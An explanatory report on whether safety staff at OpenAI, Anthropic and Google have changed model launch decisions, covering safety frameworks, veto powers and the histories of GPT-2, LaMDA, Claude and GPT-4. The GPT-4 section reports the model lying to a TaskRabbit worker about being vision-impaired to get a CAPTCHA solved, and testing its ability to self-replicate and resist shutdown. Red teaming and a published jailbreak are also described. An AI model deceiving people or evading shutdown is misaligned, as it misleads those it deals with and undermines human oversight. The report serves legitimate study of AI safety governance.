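# Have safety staff inside AI companies changed decisions to release models?

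## Who decides when an AI model is released, and what do safety staff do?

Companies that build large AI models employ safety staff to find, measure or reduce harm from those models. These staff test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, try prompts meant to make it misbehave, build filters around it and write up what they find. Someone then makes a launch decision, which covers whether to release the model or feature, when, to whom and with what safeguards. Three of the leading developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that makes Gemini.

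Outsiders care whether safety staff affect launches largely because some people argue that those worried about AI can reduce its dangers by working at the companies that build it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), applies this argument to a whole company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". Someone deciding whether to take such a job would want to know which choices earlier safety staff changed.

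### From training to release

A model starts in pretraining, a long run on thousands of chips in which it learns to predict text by processing an enormous amount of it. Safety staff have a modest role at this stage. Some filter the training data, and security staff protect the weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. Safety concerns can still delay pretraining. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend.

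Next, in post-training, developers train the raw model further on worked examples and graded attempts at tasks, so that it follows instructions and refuses some of them. Developers apply methods from alignment research at this stage. They can also use post-training to make a "helpful-only" version for testers, which answers any request, including harmful ones.

Testers want that version for capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. Refusals can fail, so testers need to know what the model could do without them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one such evaluation. Before launching GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, the company gave outside biology experts a helpful-only model, had them try scenarios they devised themselves, and asked them to score how much the model would help a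 novice and how much it would help an expert like them.

Evaluators then compare the results with a threshold, the level of capability at which the company's safety framework (its written policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards) requires stronger protection. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), evaluators also set "alert thresholds", which a model should reach before it gets to the level requiring stronger protection. How much evaluators learn depends partly on the testing window, the time they have with a model before its release date, and partly on whether the model is still changing. If post-training continues, the released version differs from the one they tested, so Google checks later versions for material gains in capability and may rerun lighter forms of the tests.

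Red teaming is a less orderly process in which people deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully, to find its faults before others do. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 such exercises in 2025, according to the company's *Progress Report* (2026), and over 70 outside experts helped assess the risks of GPT-4o, according to OpenAI (2024). Software now does part of this work. Anthropic aimed to build a method that finds as many jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined, using the filters against chemical and biological weapons as the test case. In October 2026 it announced that an automated system had met this goal, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

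The faults that testers find feed into the safeguards. In the log of policy changes that Anthropic (2026) maintains, a plan from October 2024 has four layers:

- limits on which users get which version of the model
- classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests and answers in real time
- slower monitoring that examines conversations afterwards
- a procedure for patching new jailbreaks quickly

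Staff write all this up, the decision-makers decide whether to release the model, and the company usually publishes a system card, its report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows one model through most of these stages, with chapters on training, safeguards during use, capability assessments, outside testing, monitoring after launch and "trusted access". Google at first withheld Argon from the public and gave it to a limited group, as AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that September. Practitioners call this a staged release, in which a company releases a model in steps, to more people or in larger versions, while watching for harm.

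Companies often use a model internally before releasing it to the public, and this internal deployment can begin with less review. Google's framework requires a finding that safeguards against misuse are adequate before external deployment but not before internal deployment. For the risk that the model itself undermines human control, the review also covers high-risk internal uses.

### Which safety staff take part in a launch

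People described as "the safety team" vary widely in how involved they are in a launch. Alignment researchers are usually the least involved. They study how to make models, including much more capable future ones, do what people intend, and a year's work may produce a paper or a training method. A launch can ordinarily go ahead without their agreement. However, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, calls for alignment evaluations as well as capability evaluations in its regular risk reports, so some alignment researchers now supply evidence on models that are about to be released or already in use.

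The staff who test for dangerous capabilities are much closer to the release decision, because their results determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI divides this work by subject. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

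Misuse and product-safety staff focus on how customers will use the model. At OpenAI they write the usage policies, monitor the model's behaviour in production, take enforcement action and share what they learn with teams working at earlier stages, according to the company's update for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). Much of their work falls after launch, but they are also the people who know whether the filters are ready. Policy reviewers check a planned launch against the company's principles, its content rules and the law. Google has expert reviewers do this for both models and the applications built on them.

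So a company can make deep cuts to its alignment research without changing any launch, or delay a launch because of a capability test that its alignment researchers had no part in. News about "safety" at a company doesn't always bear on releases. Reporting lines also matter. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. The same executive now receives warnings about a model and oversees the research schedule they could disrupt.

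### The powers to report, recommend and veto

People who take part in a launch decision can have any of three powers. An employee with the power to report can present a finding to the people who decide. A person or group with the power to recommend gives a formal opinion on the launch itself, which the decision-makers may accept or reject. If someone has a veto, the launch cannot go ahead until they agree.

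At OpenAI, safety staff as a group can make recommendations about a release, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets up a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders to judge what safeguards a model needs. The group can recommend deployment, more evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decision. The committee can delay a launch over safety concerns, as Peters reported for The Verge in 2024, so the power closest to a safety veto belongs to directors rather than staff. In the GPT-4 period, a joint panel with Microsoft, the Deployment Safety Board, also reviewed major releases. The framework's text on these roles dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation"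 of how the company manages the most serious risks.

Anthropic gives one employee more power over releases. Internal experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development plans that depend on it. The officer's listed duties include approving deployment decisions. Read literally, this gives a veto to one person whose job is safety. However, the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, so it is hard to know whether a veto would stop a release.

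Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps govern the company, usually learn of the decision afterwards. They must explicitly approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. Ordinary staff can report alleged breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports.

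Google has published the least about who decides. Its *Progress Report* names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that "approves model releases", but doesn't list the forum's members. The *Frontier Safety Framework* allows external deployment only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk, and its one-paragraph section on governance doesn't identify any office or person. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called that section "thin". The published documents don't show whether any safety employee at Google DeepMind has a seat on the forum with a veto, or whether safety staff only send it reports.

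Formal powers also don't fully show who has influence in practice. If leadership never dares reject a recommendation, it works like a veto. Someone with a formal veto may leave it unused for years because their job depends on the chief executive. We therefore need to look at actual cases to judge whether written rules constrain anyone.

### What counts as a changed launch

A launch decision can change in six ways:

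- Cancellation: the company drops the model or feature.
- Delay: the release happens later than planned.
- Narrower access: fewer people get the model, or only vetted ones.
- Removed features: the model ships without some ability, such as browsing the web or imitating voices.
- Added safeguards: the same model ships with more filters, monitoring or limits on use.
- A retrained model: developers send it back to post-training, and a different version ships.

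Companies have recently changed releases in at least two ways. Google narrowed access to Argon, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Outsiders can roughly gauge how far a delay sets a company back, since Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" among American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Added safeguards are harder to interpret. A company plans many of them from the start, so their presence at launch is weak evidence that anyone objected. Both recent changes became public through company announcements, which leaves open whether safety staff pressed for them or only carried them out.

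A change of process is a weaker result than any of the six. New review steps, a longer form or another committee may make a different launch decision more likely in the future, but until such a decision is made, every model ships as it would have anyway. Better tests are also a weaker result. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, outside assessors reviewed the company's experiments on how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Their comments led OpenAI to change the experiments, which improved the evidence but does not establish that the release decision changed. Anthropic's new experimental rule of waiting 14 days before it applies a frontier-advancing model to research on improving future models is also a change of process. It restricts a use inside the company and does not change the public launch date.

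### Where the evidence comes from

Companies' own reports are the fullest source on what testers did, and they sometimes include unflattering facts. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. But Anthropic itself also judged the resulting risk minimal. Amodei conceded the general problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outside testing only partly solves this problem. Under contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025, assessors needed its written approval before publishing work on unreleased models. Anthropic has since gone further and begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get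 access like an employee's.

Leaks can reveal arguments that a company would leave out of a report, but readers often cannot verify the leaks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to Constantin's account, both sides agreed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for this work, so outsiders can be fairly confident of that. They can be much less confident about whether a team still existed, because the two sides disagreed.

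Testimony to a court or legislature is stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation because witnesses can be punished for lying, though they mostly answer only the questions they are asked. People who write resignation letters have first-hand knowledge and are no longer protecting their jobs, but they are disproportionately people who lost an argument inside the company. An evaluator who persuaded the company to delay a model for a month has little reason to resign over it, and confidentiality obligations may prevent them from telling anyone.

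## Which models were held back before ChatGPT?

At least three companies held back a language model, citing safety, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, from 2020 Google held back the chatbot it later named LaMDA, and in 2022 Anthropic held back its first Claude.

### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was only pretrained, on 40 gigabytes of web text. Given an opening, it could often continue with a page or more of coherent prose. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the malicious uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abusive or fake content on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, and published a much smaller version.

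OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work. At best, then, the company could limit who did so first and give the field some time to talk. In May it committed to a staged release:

| 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Withheld the full model, training code and data |
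| May | 355 million | Shared the two larger versions with chosen partners and published sample outputs for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | Published early results from partners and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published the full model and a detector for its text |

OpenAI's early posts give the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million parameters. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the last stage of the release to 5 November, a little under nine months after the announcement.

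*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's technical report, says the gaps between releases were meant to allow time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Some findings by OpenAI and its partners were worrying. In August, OpenAI reported that Cornell University researchers had shown people articles that a person had selected from GPT-2's output. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for ideologies including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone.

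Yet in November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing. Few people had access to the strongest version, so that finding is hard to interpret. But the 774-million-parameter version had been public since August without causing harm that OpenAI could see, and Cornell's subjects rated it nearly as credible as the full model (6.72 out of 10, against 6.91). OpenAI gave that small gap in credibility as a reason to release the full model.

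Critics suspected that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for publicity. A former OpenAI intern discussed "the accusations that OpenAI is motivated by hype-generation" in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), though the writer had been "pretty shocked" by the quality of the model's text. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up. The online magazine The Gradient published essays on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described many press reports about AI research becoming too dangerous to release, while *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that researchers have to consider how people will misuse what they publish.

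The February post gave critics some reason to suspect a publicity motive, since it showed hand-picked samples and ended with a recruitment pitch. But publicity alone doesn't explain why OpenAI then spent months on partner studies and detection research that drew far less attention. OpenAI could have been motivated by both publicity and concern about misuse. EFF's complaint is stronger, because most of the evidence on misuse appeared after the warning.

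Policy staff clearly shaped the release, but they most likely designed a cautious launch for leaders who already wanted one. Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who both worked on policy, signed the February post, and Brundage's name comes first on the May update. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, then one of OpenAI's research leaders, also signed the February post. OpenAI had predicted in its charter nearly a year earlier that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. None of its posts describes anyone talking an executive out of a full release.

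The delay didn't stop others from building similar models. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. But the delay influenced what other developers published. The AI company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted a similar approach, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. Other developers had released larger models by November, but OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan so that the field would have one complete test case.

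*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release four years after the argument over GPT-2. OpenAI had picked GPT-2's testers itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, because testers picked by a company may fear losing that access if they publish unflattering results.

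### Google's LaMDA, 2020 to 2022

At Google, the people building a chatbot wanted to release it, but executives refused. An engineer, Daniel De Freitas, had started it as a side project called Meena. Google described Meena publicly in January 2020 but did not release a demo for outsiders, citing unsolved challenges with safety and bias (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*).

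De Freitas and a colleague, Noam Shazeer, repeatedly asked Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, then to build it into Google Assistant, and then to offer a public demo, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Executives turned them down several times. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, personally asked the two to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, which released its own chatbot to the public the following year. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Google's restraint therefore delayed its own release for longer than it delayed public access to this kind of chatbot.

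People at Google cited both safety and reputation as reasons for holding back its chatbot. When the Meena team proposed a limited release like OpenAI's, leadership said the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, the project's first product manager. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on the renamed and much larger model, supported that worry, reporting that making the model bigger improved the quality of its conversation more than its safety and factual accuracy. Google's search chief, Prabhakar Raghavan, later testified that releasing the technology was "not quite yet responsible" because of "factuality and toxicity" (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*).

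In *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Nemade instead emphasized to Kantrowitz that the main obstacles were public relations and the memory of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into supporting Hitler in 2016. Other current and former employees told Fox Business that executives feared for Google's reputation and its search advertising. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, Pichai and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, told a staff meeting after ChatGPT appeared that Google had to move conservatively because of its size and the "reputational risk".

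These reasons overlap, since a toxic answer both harms a user and embarrasses the company. Raghavan also had an interest in citing caution, because he was testifying in an antitrust trial where it helped Google's defence. The Justice Department, which needed to show that consumers had suffered, argued that Google had held the technology back to protect its search monopoly. Nemade had less to defend, but he stopped working on the chatbot in 2020, so his account is good evidence only for the early refusals.

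Safety reviewers probably had some effect. A Google spokesman said that the chatbot had gone through many reviews over the years and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons. Pichai announced the principles behind the early refusal in 2018, around the time of an employee revolt over a military contract, so staff outside any safety team also deserve some of the credit.

But Google's internal critics may have affected LaMDA's launch through the controversy they caused, without convincing the company's leaders. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA and complained about it to colleagues. Google said it had not fired her and called the research insufficiently rigorous. Fox Business reported that disputes like this one made executives warier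 of public demos. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said the company considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 but dropped the idea after his claim that the program was sentient caused an internal row. Google has said his concerns had no merit, and Lemoine is the only source for the abandoned launch.

Google did loosen its restrictions before ChatGPT, and by October 2022 it was offering narrow LaMDA demos through an app called AI Test Kitchen, with filters and methods for keeping conversations on topic (Google, 2022). More than a million people used ChatGPT within five days of its launch. Employees at Google and Meta felt pressure to move faster, perhaps at the expense of safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). Meta had released its own chatbot, BlenderBot, three months before ChatGPT, and its chief AI scientist,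 Yann LeCun, said the public found it boring "because it was made safe".

On 6 February 2023, about two months after Pichai and Dean had defended waiting, Google announced a test of Bard, its own chatbot built on LaMDA (Fortune, 2023). Google had been improving LaMDA's safety for years, but two more months of work probably didn't remove the faults that had justified refusing release since 2020. The amount Google stood to lose by waiting had changed much more. The Justice Department treated this speed as proof that the earlier caution was commercial. The speed falls just short of proof, because even a company that cared only about harm could reasonably conclude that withholding a chatbot achieves less once a rival has released one. Still, it suggests that the safety objections had prevailed when Google had little to lose by heeding them. Nemade believes Google would have kept withholding the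 technology if OpenAI had not put pressure on it to release.

### Anthropic's first Claude, 2022

Anthropic had a stronger commercial reason to launch than Google did, because it was a start-up of roughly 50 people with no search business to protect. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it.

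*Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile by Perrigo, places the decision in the summer, about three months before ChatGPT came out, when the company had "just finished training" the chatbot. The dates are compatible if training and the debate about release continued for some months after the first version existed. Perrigo attributes the choice to Amodei, the chief executive, who worried about what releasing the model might do and wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and possibly more dangerous systems. The profile is independent of the company, but it draws on interviews with Amodei and nine senior employees, so it is not much of a check on their motives. TIME disclosed that Salesforce, whose chief executive owns the magazine, had invested in Anthropic.

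Amodei repeated this explanation in a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026. He said Anthropic had feared that releasing the model would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely.

Neither account describes safety staff persuading a reluctant boss. Amodei, his sister Daniela and Clark had all signed the GPT-2 announcement in 2019, and they went on to co-found Anthropic. By 2022, people who had favoured holding back GPT-2 were running a company. Claude is therefore good evidence that a worried chief executive can stop a launch, but not much evidence of what a worried employee can do.

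Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. The company explained that month that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. Amodei later said more bluntly that someone else had started the race, so Anthropic could go ahead. Both explanations were based on what rivals had released, and neither included a safety test that Claude had to pass first.

Perrigo estimates that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei thinks the company probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. In return, Amodei says, "probably the world gained a few months". The decision also earned Anthropic credibility among people worried about AI, many of whom took it as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money.

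The dates roughly fit that estimate. If Anthropic had launched in late summer, the public race might have begun about three months sooner, or about half a year sooner with a spring launch. But this assumes that a chatbot from a little-known start-up would have caused the same frenzy as ChatGPT. Amodei has also said that a couple of other companies could already see how powerful these models were, so keeping Claude private did not hide the opportunity from the rivals best placed to take it. When Perrigo asked about the decision in 2024, Amodei said he suspected it had been right, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

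## What did months of testing change about GPT-4?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, launched ChatGPT in November on an older model, GPT-3.5, and released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Between GPT-4's training and release, staff and outside experts tested it, and OpenAI retrained it to refuse harmful requests more often. This work clearly changed how the model behaved. There is much less evidence that it changed the release date, and Microsoft offered the public a chatbot based on GPT-4 before OpenAI had finished testing.

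### Six months or eight

OpenAI has given two figures for the length of this period. In its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, it wrote that it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model. The first version of the *GPT-4 System Card* said OpenAI had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. A later version changed this to six months and explained in a footnote that some safety work, such as tests of earlier versions of the model, had begun sooner.

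Early August to mid-March is a little over seven months, so "eight" is right only if August and March count as whole months. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) reports that the outside experts' part of the work lasted six months, which matches the "six" figure. The two figures probably have different starting points.

OpenAI most likely used "finished training" to mean that pretraining was complete, because it went on fine-tuning the model with human feedback throughout the six or eight months that followed. That time therefore included work that any chatbot needs, as well as testing for dangers.

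OpenAI tested GPT-4 in rounds. It guessed which areas were riskiest, had people probe them, added safeguards and tested again. It ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release. Staff had already tested several similar versions, but acting on a serious new fault found then would have meant disrupting the launch.

### What the testers found

OpenAI began recruiting outside testers in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, disinformation, law and healthcare. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), the weapons experts on OpenAI's red team had access to early versions of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. Most other researchers who tried to get dangerous information out of ChatGPT that winter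 had to work against its safeguards.

These experts asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions about weapons. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy, and OpenAI judged that it would most help people without scientific training. But many of its answers were too vague to use or contained errors, especially when testers asked for multi-step instructions.

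OpenAI also reported that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. But one of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, told the Financial Times that he had used GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent, with plug-ins that supplied it with scientific papers and other sources. The accounts may differ because of the plug-ins, or because OpenAI did not count suggesting a compound as engineering one. The system card describes a similar but harmless exercise, in which a tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools and a web search and used them to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI acknowledged that the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds.

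The cybersecurity results were less worrying. GPT-4 could explain some software vulnerabilities and draft realistic phishing emails, but it was poor at building working attacks.

An anonymous tester told the Financial Times in 2025 that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Outsiders can't check this, but it is plausible because OpenAI's testers started from guesses and adjusted as results came in. If it is true, a few weeks of testing would have missed them. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says the same Financial Times report gave the testing time as six months for GPT-4 and days for o3, a later OpenAI model.

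### How the model changed

OpenAI turned the testers' findings into training data. For example, it collected more data to teach the model to refuse requests for help making dangerous chemicals. It also used GPT-4 as a grader. Staff wrote a rubric that GPT-4 used to classify each answer as a good refusal, a bad refusal (such as an evasive or rambling one), disallowed content or a safe reply. The grade became part of the reward signal in further training.

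This process rewarded the model for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones, so it made GPT-4 less restrictive in some cases. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows an early version refusing to help a user find cheap cigarettes, and the later version warning against smoking and then suggesting where to look.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. GPT-4 also followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often when responding to sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice. On a standard set of prompts, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

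All three figures compare GPT-4 with an older model, and none compares the early GPT-4 with the released version. They therefore combine the effect of the testing with every other difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To compare the early and released versions, OpenAI mostly published pairs of answers. When asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, or how to launder money without detection, the early version gave suggestions and the released version declined. OpenAI acknowledged cherry-picking these examples, so they show that the model changed but not by how much.

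One of the few before-and-after numbers measures accuracy. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to make up fewer facts, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from about 30% for an earlier version to about 60%.

OpenAI released GPT-4 knowing that it still had faults. The launch version would write a program to calculate people's attractiveness from their race and gender, a failure in the system card that the Federation of American Scientists highlighted. OpenAI also published a working jailbreak that used the system message, the standing instructions a developer gives the model, and called this one of the most effective attacks. The company's first safety framework came nine months later, so at launch it had no published threshold for which faults should stop a release.

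### The autonomy tests

OpenAI also gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that wanted to know whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down.

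The testers broke the problem into smaller tasks, such as running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. In one trial, a TaskRabbit worker asked whether the model was a robot that needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The model replied that it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

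ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of doing so. However, ARC could not fine-tune the model for these tasks, and it never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model. The Federation of American Scientists reported that ARC called its testing so far "insufficient for many reasons".

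OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for those further experiments. ARC's results somewhat reassured OpenAI about the launch, but the company had not made the launch depend on a complete test. Because the results were good, nobody learned whether bad ones would have stopped the release.

### The feature OpenAI held back

OpenAI demonstrated at launch that GPT-4 could accept images as well as text, but it widely released only text input. It gave image input to a single partner, and said in its announcement that this was to "prepare" the feature for wider availability.

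OpenAI did not give safety as the reason GPT-4 launched without image input. There is some indirect evidence that safety was the reason, since the system card did not cover image capabilities and the technical report credits an employee with leading safety evaluations for vision. Those evaluations may not have been ready. Unfinished engineering would explain the restriction equally well, so it is only possible that safety staff kept the feature out.

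The limits on text access are even weaker evidence, although the waitlist for developers might look like a staged release. OpenAI explained that it was balancing capacity with demand and expected to be "severely capacity constrained", meaning short of computing power.

### Whether testing delayed the release

OpenAI said it spent six months on GPT-4 before launch partly because it worried about "acceleration risk", the danger that a launch would intensify the race between developers, lower safety standards and bring powerful AI sooner.

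The company then asked forecasters, recruited for their record in forecasting competitions, how changes to the launch would affect this risk. They predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months or launching it with less publicity than GPT-3 would reduce acceleration. The technical report credits four people, including Daniel Kokotajlo, with work on acceleration forecasting.

OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. It explained that it doubted a quiet launch would help much, because recent releases had shown that low publicity has limited effect when people can easily try a striking new ability. But it published no reason for rejecting the delay. The forecast that waiting would reduce one risk was not quite a recommendation to wait, and OpenAI called its forecasting method experimental, so it may have thought the benefits of releasing were larger than the benefit of waiting. Still,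 the forecast was the evidence from this period that bore most directly on the release date, and it apparently did not change that date.

The months OpenAI did take may not have been a delay either. A sceptical forum post, *GPT-4′s release was delayed by ~8 months*, suggests that OpenAI may have needed the time to make the raw model useful, with safety testing done in parallel and adding little to the schedule. The post presents this as a guess, but OpenAI's announcement partly supports it. Before fine-tuning, the model needed careful prompting even "to know that it should answer the questions", so OpenAI could not have sold it in that state in August.

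Some of the red team's work also served product development. In its instructions to Nathan Labenz, one of the testers, OpenAI encouraged testers to "explore and innovate on new potential features and products", according to Sherwood News. But most of the OpenAI red teamers Sherwood interviewed thought the company took safety seriously and had a robust process.

The testing probably delayed GPT-4's release. An early version that followed instructions existed months before launch, and OpenAI could have polished and sold it sooner if it had cared only about speed. The evidence is consistent with a delay of anywhere from a few weeks to a few months.

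### Microsoft's tests in India and the Bing launch

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, could put OpenAI's models into its own products, so the joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review Microsoft's launches too. The safety board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, although several later disputes involved both.

Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, with users in India without the panel's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, said the matter was "kind of completely ignored".

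Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first told The New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved in the India tests, but the company confirmed that it was after The New Yorker published its investigation. It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test. According to the same investigation, Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time. That is consistent with the advice if it came from more junior staff, or if OpenAI's leaders objected to the plan and then did not hear that Microsoft had carried it out.

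In February 2023 Microsoft launched a public Bing chatbot, also based on an unreleased version of GPT-4. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of launching so early, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. OpenAI staff reportedly said it might take time to reduce the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers.

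Within days, users found that Microsoft's chatbot could produce insults, falsehoods and lists of its supposed enemies. Microsoft quickly limited its responses, then spent months restoring long conversations. When the Associated Press asked about the chatbot's behaviour, Microsoft declined to comment further, according to a passage Willison quotes.

By 25 February Microsoft had given more than a million people in 169 countries access to the new Bing, as Mims (2023) reported in *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies' Guinea Pigs*. OpenAI did not run its adversarial tests on the launch version of GPT-4 until two weeks later. OpenAI held its own release until March, but members of the public were already using GPT-4 through Bing before testing was complete.

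The accounts show that people at OpenAI warned against the Bing launch and failed to stop it, but they don't establish whether those people were safety staff. OpenAI also benefits if readers believe Microsoft ignored good advice. In the GPT-4 system card, published about a month after the launch, OpenAI thanked Microsoft's Bing and safety teams for "their partnership on safe deployment".

### What OpenAI's directors heard about safety reviews

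In winter 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors that the joint safety panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays a similar account from the New Yorker, in which Toner asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features.

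These accounts agree, but they may rely on the same people. Both concern what Altman told the directors, and neither establishes that OpenAI shipped the unapproved features.

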